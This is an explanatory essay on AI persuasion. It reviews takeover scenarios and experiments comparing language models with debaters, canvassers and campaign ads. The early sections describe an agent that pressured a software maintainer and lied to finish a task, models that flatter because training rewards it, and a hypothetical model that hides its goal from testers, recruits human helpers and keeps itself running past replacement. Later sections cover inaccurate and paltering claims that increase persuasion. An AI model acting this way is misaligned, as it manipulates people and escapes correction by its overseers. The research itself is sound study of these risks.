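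*slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI could gain power with only slightly superhuman persuasion. Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler gained control of states with human abilities, so an AI could help ambitious people rise and use them as proxies. It could back many at once, drop the failures and put more effort into those making progress. A friend of the essayist objected that power resembles an efficient market, because people notice odd events and push back, whereas software stays the same until somebody patches it. The essay replies that revolutions are common, and that an AI could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did.

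The essay's examples are all people who succeeded, though it says that most people with such ambitions fail. A model could improve the odds that one succeeds by backing many candidates, but every candidate who fails might reveal its involvement. The essay's quicker route, winning over the head of an AI company, involves far fewer people.

### Linch's case

Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, made the fullest recent case in December 2026. Linch thinks that AI persuasion, now within the human range, can go well beyond it and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Linch considers superhuman persuasion a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover, and thinks many people working on AI safety wrongly treat persuasion as just one of many things to monitor.

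Linch's central examples of persuasive AI are systems substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, rather than hypnosis or secret phrases that hijack the brain. Pointing out that no magic sentence exists therefore doesn't answer Linch. A better answer is that great persuaders rely on more than words. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* notes that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled followers through drugs and power games, and that the same words work differently when a frightening man, a child or an AI says them.

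The emphasis on the earliest routes fits the second premise, since the first systems able to cause serious trouble will probably be the ones that most need human help. It also makes the argument depend on the order in which abilities arrive. According to a note added to the essay, most of it predates a report by the evaluator METR on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards seeing a pause on AI as the greater priority, but stands by much of the analysis.

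The change weakens the claim that persuasion comes early more than the claim that it is dangerous. If AI takes over AI research first, that research might then produce persuasive skill and several other abilities in quick succession, much as in Bostrom's scenario. That would shorten both the period in which a model needed people and the time people had to prepare. Another commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* had guessed at a similar order because evolution has selected humans strongly for persuasion and hardly at all for mathematics, so it should be easier for machines to surpass them at mathematics.

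In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes AI agents that escape or hack seriously but doubts that they foreshadow a rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force, because seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people suggest. Steckler would rather focus on nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in military settings, partly because many of the remedies are the same. The piece quotes a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which AI agents come to run an AI company while governments and armies grow fully dependent on its systems. In that scenario, people hand over control when the systems do useful work, so the AI doesn't need to persuade them with arguments.

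Besides takeover, Linch's case includes two outcomes that don't require the AI to hold power, or even to have a plan. Very persuasive AI could leave people with false beliefs just when they have to make decisions about AI, or fix in place preferences that they would have dropped after more thought.

### Three things people call an AI's aims

People use the phrase "the AI's own aims" for three quite different things, and each needs a different part of the argument.

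In one case, the model has an ordinary assigned goal but uses means that nobody approved. The agent that pressed the software maintainer is an example, since people had set its task. All five premises apply, but on a small scale. The model meets one obstacle, finds one person who could remove it, and succeeds if that person gives in before anyone checks the log. It needs no grand plan, superhuman skill or goal that lasts beyond the task. A single run usually does limited damage, but a company may start a million runs.

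Commentators disagree about whether such events foreshadow anything worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien place the incident in a sequence with agents that broke loose inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies. Steckler accepts that the incidents are serious but rejects the extrapolation. Even if the extrapolation is wrong, evidence that a model will sometimes lie to finish a task is worrying for anyone who plans to give it larger tasks.

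If people rate agreeable answers more highly and a company trains its model on those ratings, the model becomes more agreeable, whether or not it ever represents flattery as a goal. Linch calls this "metastrategic" persuasion, because the optimising happens a level above the conversation. Burtell and Woodside (2023) likewise note in *Artificial Influence* that systems may persuade people without being designed to. Gausen worries that training for short-term preferences could select for traits that seem helpful at first but harm people later.

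In this case, the objection about intentions is correct but changes little. The argument no longer needs the second and third premises, because the model has no project that requires help. It needs only weak versions of the others: training produces a tendency that nobody approved, the tendency affects people, and nobody corrects it. The fifth premise becomes easier to satisfy, because each conversation looks harmless and there is no plot to expose.

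A model could still gain helpers through its disposition. One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable, not especially clever AI whose talented admirers start acting on its behalf, for example by improving it or discrediting its critics, perhaps without being asked. The commenter adds that the most useful recruits, young engineers and security experts, seem surprisingly resistant to such attachments.

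Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly have in mind a model with a stable hidden goal, and this case needs all five premises in their strongest form. The model must keep the same unapproved goal across many conversations, hide it from the people testing it and get repeated help without anyone noticing that the pieces are connected. Hidden goals are hard to test for because a model that had one would have reason to behave well under observation, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against a hidden goal, though it is not evidence for one. Companies also keep retraining and replacing their systems, so unless the plan was quick, the model would have to pass the goal on to a successor or persuade somebody to keep the old version running.

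## How persuasive current models are in experiments

A scammer's chatbot and a model recruiting helpers for itself would both need to change what people believe or do. Until 2025, experiments suggested that models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) screened 112 papers and pooled seven that directly compared the two, covering 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

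That average covers very different experiments. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Nearly half of the participants came from one study, in which Zhongren Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements. Results varied between the studies much more than chance would explain. No single factor (model, format or subject) reliably explained the variation. Together the three accounted for about 82% of it, but with only 12 results, that figure could easily be due to chance.

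Later experiments have mostly put newer models into live conversations, and the models have usually come out ahead.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiments to give people the best possible chance of being more persuasive than the models. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants chatted by text, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the other party was a person or a model.

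In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 132 members of the public, 87 people who had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 world-championship-level debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points on the 100-point scale. The debaters moved it 6.0 points less, and no individual human persuader did better than the AI.

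The researchers then gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers handicapped the AI. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to send 54. The handicapped version had to wait as long as a debater and write as little. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target every day:

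new target = (51 − p × average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here 51 is the intended message length in words, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If messages averaged 61 words at the halfway point, the target for the remaining conversations would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
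| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When limited to a human pace, the AI only matched the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say in fifteen minutes, with little sign here of special insight into people. A fraudster would have no reason to slow a chatbot down, so this result doesn't make potential victims safer. But an advantage that comes mainly from volume falls short of superhuman persuasion in the strict sense.

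Some of the gap may come from the rules of the chat, which stopped everyone from copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to keep out AI-written text, but a campaigner with a file of prepared answers would lose less time. The debaters and other human persuaders don't seem to have lost because they chose the wrong tactics. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

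Debating is also a different skill from persuading a stranger who has no interest in a debate, so the third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who approach members of the public to win support or donations. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it 5.9 points more, so its effect was nearly twice theirs.

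Canvassers might be more persuasive in person, where they can read facial expressions. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite two findings that should lower expectations. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and high-quality listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

A formal debating contest produced a much closer result. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates, and five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness and evidence. Formal debates normally give each side equal time, which would remove most of the advantage the AI had in the chats. The raters were also judging how well each side performed,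 and a debater can win without changing anyone's mind.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

People often have no firm view on policy questions such as those in the British experiments, and are harder to persuade about candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in three countries (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American part. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers randomly paired each of them with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot had instructions to be positive, respectful and factual, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The conversation lasted only three rounds of messages (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots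 can persuade voters*, 2025).

The effects on Americans were modest. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, when the conversation was about policy, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

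A likely reason for the difference is that by late 2024 most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years. The effect was again above 10 points in the same team's Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters can have had such settled views.

Waldron estimates that the 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of advertisements that other researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object to such comparisons because the figures for advertisements come from different participants in different settings. They ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models.

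In August 2025, Chen and colleagues had some participants watch a human advocate argue in a video of 30 to 60 seconds and others chat with a model, while a placebo group saw nothing political. One question was whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. The other question was whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. The chatbots argued against the increase and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the video on this question blank, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants, and both figures are smaller than the chatbots' effect.

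A second experiment in November used newer models and had them argue against each participant's existing view. The table gives each model's effect in percentage points.

| Model | Experiment | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 19.3 | 16.7 |
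| GPT-5 | November | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Grok 4 was tested both times and its effect also fell, so the change of design must explain at least some of the drop in the November figures. The lower figures therefore don't show that newer models are less persuasive.

Claude models came first in every comparison, and Grok 4 came last in all but one. The November estimates for immigration are very imprecise. The ranking is more reliable for the minimum wage, where Claude led Grok by 6 points, about three times the margin of error. A separate study by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a Claude model was the most persuasive of those tested. All the models in the November experiment were more persuasive when arguing for the more left-wing position. This could be because of the models, the two issues, or the kind of conservatives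 who sign up for online surveys.

The chats were longer than the video they were compared with. A typical August chat had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted at most a minute.

The August experiment also helps explain why recent results differ from the meta-analysis. The earlier study by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, which supplied nearly half of the meta-analysis's participants, also used live conversations in a very similar survey, but found no significant difference between the chatbot and the advertisements. Since both studies used conversation, the format can't explain the change, but better models probably do.

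### Donations and signatures

Participants can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a chat of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

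Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two is better established, at 14.7 pence with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Participants could give at most a pound, which they had only just received, so it is unknown whether the same skill would persuade someone to make a monthly payment from their wages.

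In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition, and pressed the button to sign. The researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and told participants the truth afterwards.

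The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. In September 2025, a conversation with a model raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and participants gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus on average. In March 2026, with some newer models and strategies chosen to produce action, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points. The researchers compared these effects with those in other petition experiments and found them similar to the effects of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger, though the earlier results varied a lot.

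Changes in attitude didn't predict changes in behaviour. The petition researchers compared how much each combination of model and instructions raised support for the petition with how many extra signatures it produced. If opinion drove action, the combinations that raised support most should also have produced the most extra signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the September experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the March one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

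So few data points can't rule out a real connection. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for eight points is wider still. The March strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. These results also don't show that a person's opinion has no bearing on whether they sign.

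Two other results are stronger evidence that persuasion and mobilisation are separate. In September, instructions to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other instructions, but produced no more signatures. And attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A conversation can get a sympathiser to act without changing their opinion. Fraud and a model's attempts to get help both depend on what people do, so a trial that measures only opinions could be misleading about which models are best at getting people to act.

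### How long the effects last

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, gave early evidence that the effects of AI persuasion can last. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a GPT-4 model argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later.

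In later studies of political persuasion, the effects faded much more. Roughly a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a British study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that about half remained after a month, according to News Central TV. The contest with debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up, and the AI kept only 14% of its effect after five to ten months.

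The human persuaders in that contest kept even less of their effect, which fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over them shrank to 1.5 points. The AI's effects didn't fade any faster than the humans', though Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect they would. Long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions adopted without much thought tend to wear off sooner. The results for giving were different. When participants in the donation experiment got a fresh £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

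These studies differ in subject, delay and method, so they can't show how quickly opinions drift back or whether conspiracy beliefs are a special case. How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. A campaigner who reaches voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last for days, and a scammer needs it to last only until the victim sends the money. Someone who wants to change a country's politics would have to persuade people repeatedly.

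### How far the results reach

These trials show that current models can be more persuasive than skilled strangers and short campaign videos when they converse by text with people who are willing to talk to them. The models don't need to pass for human to do this. Participants in Lin's experiments knew they were talking to a machine, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

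The most recent models in the trials were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The voter studies of December 2025 used older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Stronger models were in everyday use by December 2026, and these experiments don't measure how much more persuasive those models are.

The human competition also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, some of whom may be more persuasive than debaters. More importantly, none of the human persuaders knew the people they were writing to. A doctor or an old friend starts with trust that a debater has to earn in 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against such persuaders.

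The AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so differences in age or politics are unlikely to reverse it. But every subgroup consists of people who sign up for paid online surveys, and the eight-week stealth experiment found far weaker results, so the figures may not apply to daily life.

Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the persuaders' claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' answers were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the claims, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned just as much from them.

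## What makes a model persuasive, and how much further it could go

The contest with champion debaters suggested that the AI won mainly because it could say more in the time available. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study published in *Science* in December 2025, compared that explanation with several others. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much they knew about each participant, and measured the effects on participants' agreement on a 0–100 scale. They also had a language model check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers.

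A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more.

### Size, training and instructions

Larger models were more persuasive, but persuasiveness rose slowly with size. The researchers measured size by the computing power used in a model's initial training, and each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points. Because larger models often get better training too, the researchers also gave identical training in conversation to a set of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Among these, a tenfold increase added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which developers train in different and mostly undisclosed ways, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

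Post-training, which follows the initial training and shapes how a model behaves, could matter much more than size. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that outsiders believe to be the same size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and it beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power (10^(3.5 ÷ 1.59)) to get the same gain from size alone.

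Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. One method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate examples, in this case some of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. It had no detectable effect. The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each participant's opinion had moved. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of open-weight models from 7.3 points to about 9.6.

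One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is small enough to run on a laptop. With the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues raised its effect by about half, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The highest gain they give for post-training is 51%. A group without a large computing budget could therefore build a strong persuader with none of a commercial developer's safeguards, although somebody would first have to collect tens of thousands of conversations with real people. The reward model added only 0.6 points to commercial models. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts resemble one another more, which leaves less to choose from.

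Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse in an experiment with 835 Americans. They trained a version of the same small Llama model on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. Training on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. A further stage, which taught it to favour successful arguments over unsuccessful ones, added nothing. But the 0.30 gain was measured against the model trained only on conspiracy websites, so some of it may only have reversed a loss of persuasiveness caused by that training. The experiment may also have given any model little chance to persuade, because participants read texts instead of holding conversations, and GPT-4's texts worked no better than neutral ones.

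Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model did. In the *Science* study, each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence produced the largest effect, 10.6 points, which was 27% higher. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners did worse than the simplest instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Models may be bad at these techniques, so the result doesn't show that the techniques fail when people use them.

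| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power (estimate) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers estimate that a model using the best combination of all these would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start.

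### Tailoring the message to the person

Tailoring messages to the reader, the technique that has probably caused the most public concern, produced the smallest gain in the table. Early evidence suggested that it worked well. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024, summarised by Dalmiere and colleagues) ran four studies with 1,788 participants and found that ChatGPT's messages were significantly more influential when it tailored them to the reader. The messages covered topics including exercise, the environment and donations to charity.

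Dalmiere and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81% higher than a human debater's. But the human debaters in that comparison had no personal information, so the figure combines the effect of tailoring arguments to the opponent with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person.

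Later studies mostly found smaller effects from tailoring. Political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than unmatched ones, but the difference for each person was small, according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites work by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in which tailored messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written general one. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research in which neither customised messages nor conversations persuaded people more than a single basic argument.

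Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages to the participant. They told the model what the participant thought and why, they trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and they gave the reward model the same details. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1.

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. If people's final answers typically differ by 15 points from what their first answers would predict, an experiment would need about 19,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.43 points. Smaller studies would usually fail to detect it, and the few that did detect it would overestimate it, because only an overestimate would be large enough to distinguish from chance.

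Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments, and the small effects suggest that on political questions they mostly respond to the same ones. The model without personal details could also adjust to whatever the participant typed, so the "untailored" conversations were partly tailored. None of these experiments gave a model as much information about a person as a companion chatbot might have after a year of daily conversations. They are good evidence that knowing someone's age, party and short statement of opinion adds little, but weak evidence about the effect of intimate knowledge.

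### Facts in bulk

Because the instruction to use facts had worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Changes that made a model more persuasive generally also made it produce more claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% among commercial models.

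The later contest with debaters and canvassers fits this explanation. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the pattern also held among the humans alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no detectable further advantage to being an AI. The number of claims may also explain why coaching the debaters did so little. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would add only about half a point.

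It is unclear why making more claims persuades people better. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them. In that case, a model could persuade people by giving them more arguments than they are willing to check, which is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion.

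Chen and colleagues used the same fact-based instructions in experiments on immigration and the minimum wage, and found no overall benefit. In August 2025 the instructions cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, and in November they cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with them, but the gains were well within the margin of error.

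They also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Opinions moved no further in conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers. They moved further where the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by phoning a representative, and less where it rebutted what they said. Cause and effect could run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it has already persuaded, and to rebut someone who is resisting.

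Chen and colleagues think the choice of models may explain the conflict. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts unprompted, so telling them to supply more may only crowd out other things. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was and didn't count claims, so their analysis doesn't directly test whether the number of claims affects persuasion. But their results show that the 27% gain isn't a general rule.

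The explanation also works much better for opinions than for actions. In the petition experiments, how much participants said they had learned correlated strongly (0.87) with how much their attitudes changed, but had no clear relation to whether they signed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective of eight strategies let the model mix techniques, such as emotional appeals and helping people plan the next step, and raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective strategy, raising signing by 16.2 points.

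### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the *Science* study, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's. Under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

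This could mean that falsehoods persuade better, or only that a model makes more mistakes when it produces many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. When they told one large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts on a subject and then use weaker material.

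If so, a false claim is no more persuasive than a true one, but a persuader who lies can always make more claims. That would help most where few true claims support the persuader's position.

### Whether truth has an advantage

True conclusions have better evidence behind them, so a chatbot might be more persuasive when it argues for the truth, even if it is free to lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked with a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The experiments had no neutral conversations for comparison because earlier work had found that these hardly change belief in conspiracy theories.

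| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage, and making more false claims didn't clearly help either. When promoting the theories, Gemini made false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41%, yet Claude raised belief more. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and it lowered belief by 14 points.

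Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at spreading the theories, but about as effective as before at arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued the other side after laying out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect, partly by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot could mention that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, but leave out that other recordings survive.

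Truth did have some advantages that don't show up in the averages. With the safeguards removed, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. Costello and colleagues also had some participants write a social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it. That share rose by at most 9 points when the AI argued for the theory, and the rise could be due to chance. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

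Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This correction was close to ideal, and unlike anything a scammer's victim gets, because it came immediately, addressed the specific falsehoods and had the participant's attention.

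### Arguing back

Some of a model's persuasive power may come from how people behave when they talk to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

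The proposed reason for the AI's advantage is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. Arguing strengthens a person's own view by making them think of reasons for it, so someone who just listens is easier to persuade. The advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when they received a one-way message they couldn't answer.

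PsyPost reports a different result from an experiment with 955 people, in which GPT-4o weakened conspiracy beliefs and other fringe ideas whether or not people recognised it as an AI. But those conversations had only two rounds, so people had little opportunity to argue back.

Tomaino's finding complicates the explanation based on volume. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants in the contest whether they faced a person or an AI, but a 294-word reply that arrives within a second strongly suggests an AI. When the researchers slowed and shortened the AI's replies, it made fewer claims and seemed more human. Participants may have resisted it more because they thought they were arguing with a person. The number of claims also predicted success among the human persuaders, so volume probably still explains much of the result.

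### How much further it could go

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four levels:

- that of the median human;
- that of the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale;
- that of the best humans in their field, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or a top comedian in comedy;
- superhuman ability, meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects.

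Linch puts current models between the first two levels, although they have beaten professionals in experiments. Linch counts building relationships, shaping the mood of a crowd and inventing ideologies as persuasion, and a fifteen-minute chat about policy tests little of that. But such experiments may also underestimate models. In OpenAI's test, paid raters put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of users of a Reddit debating forum. In the covert Reddit study, bots running GPT-4o changed minds at about the 98th percentile. The two tests measured different things, and the bots lied about who they were, so ability that OpenAI's test missed can't explain the whole gap.

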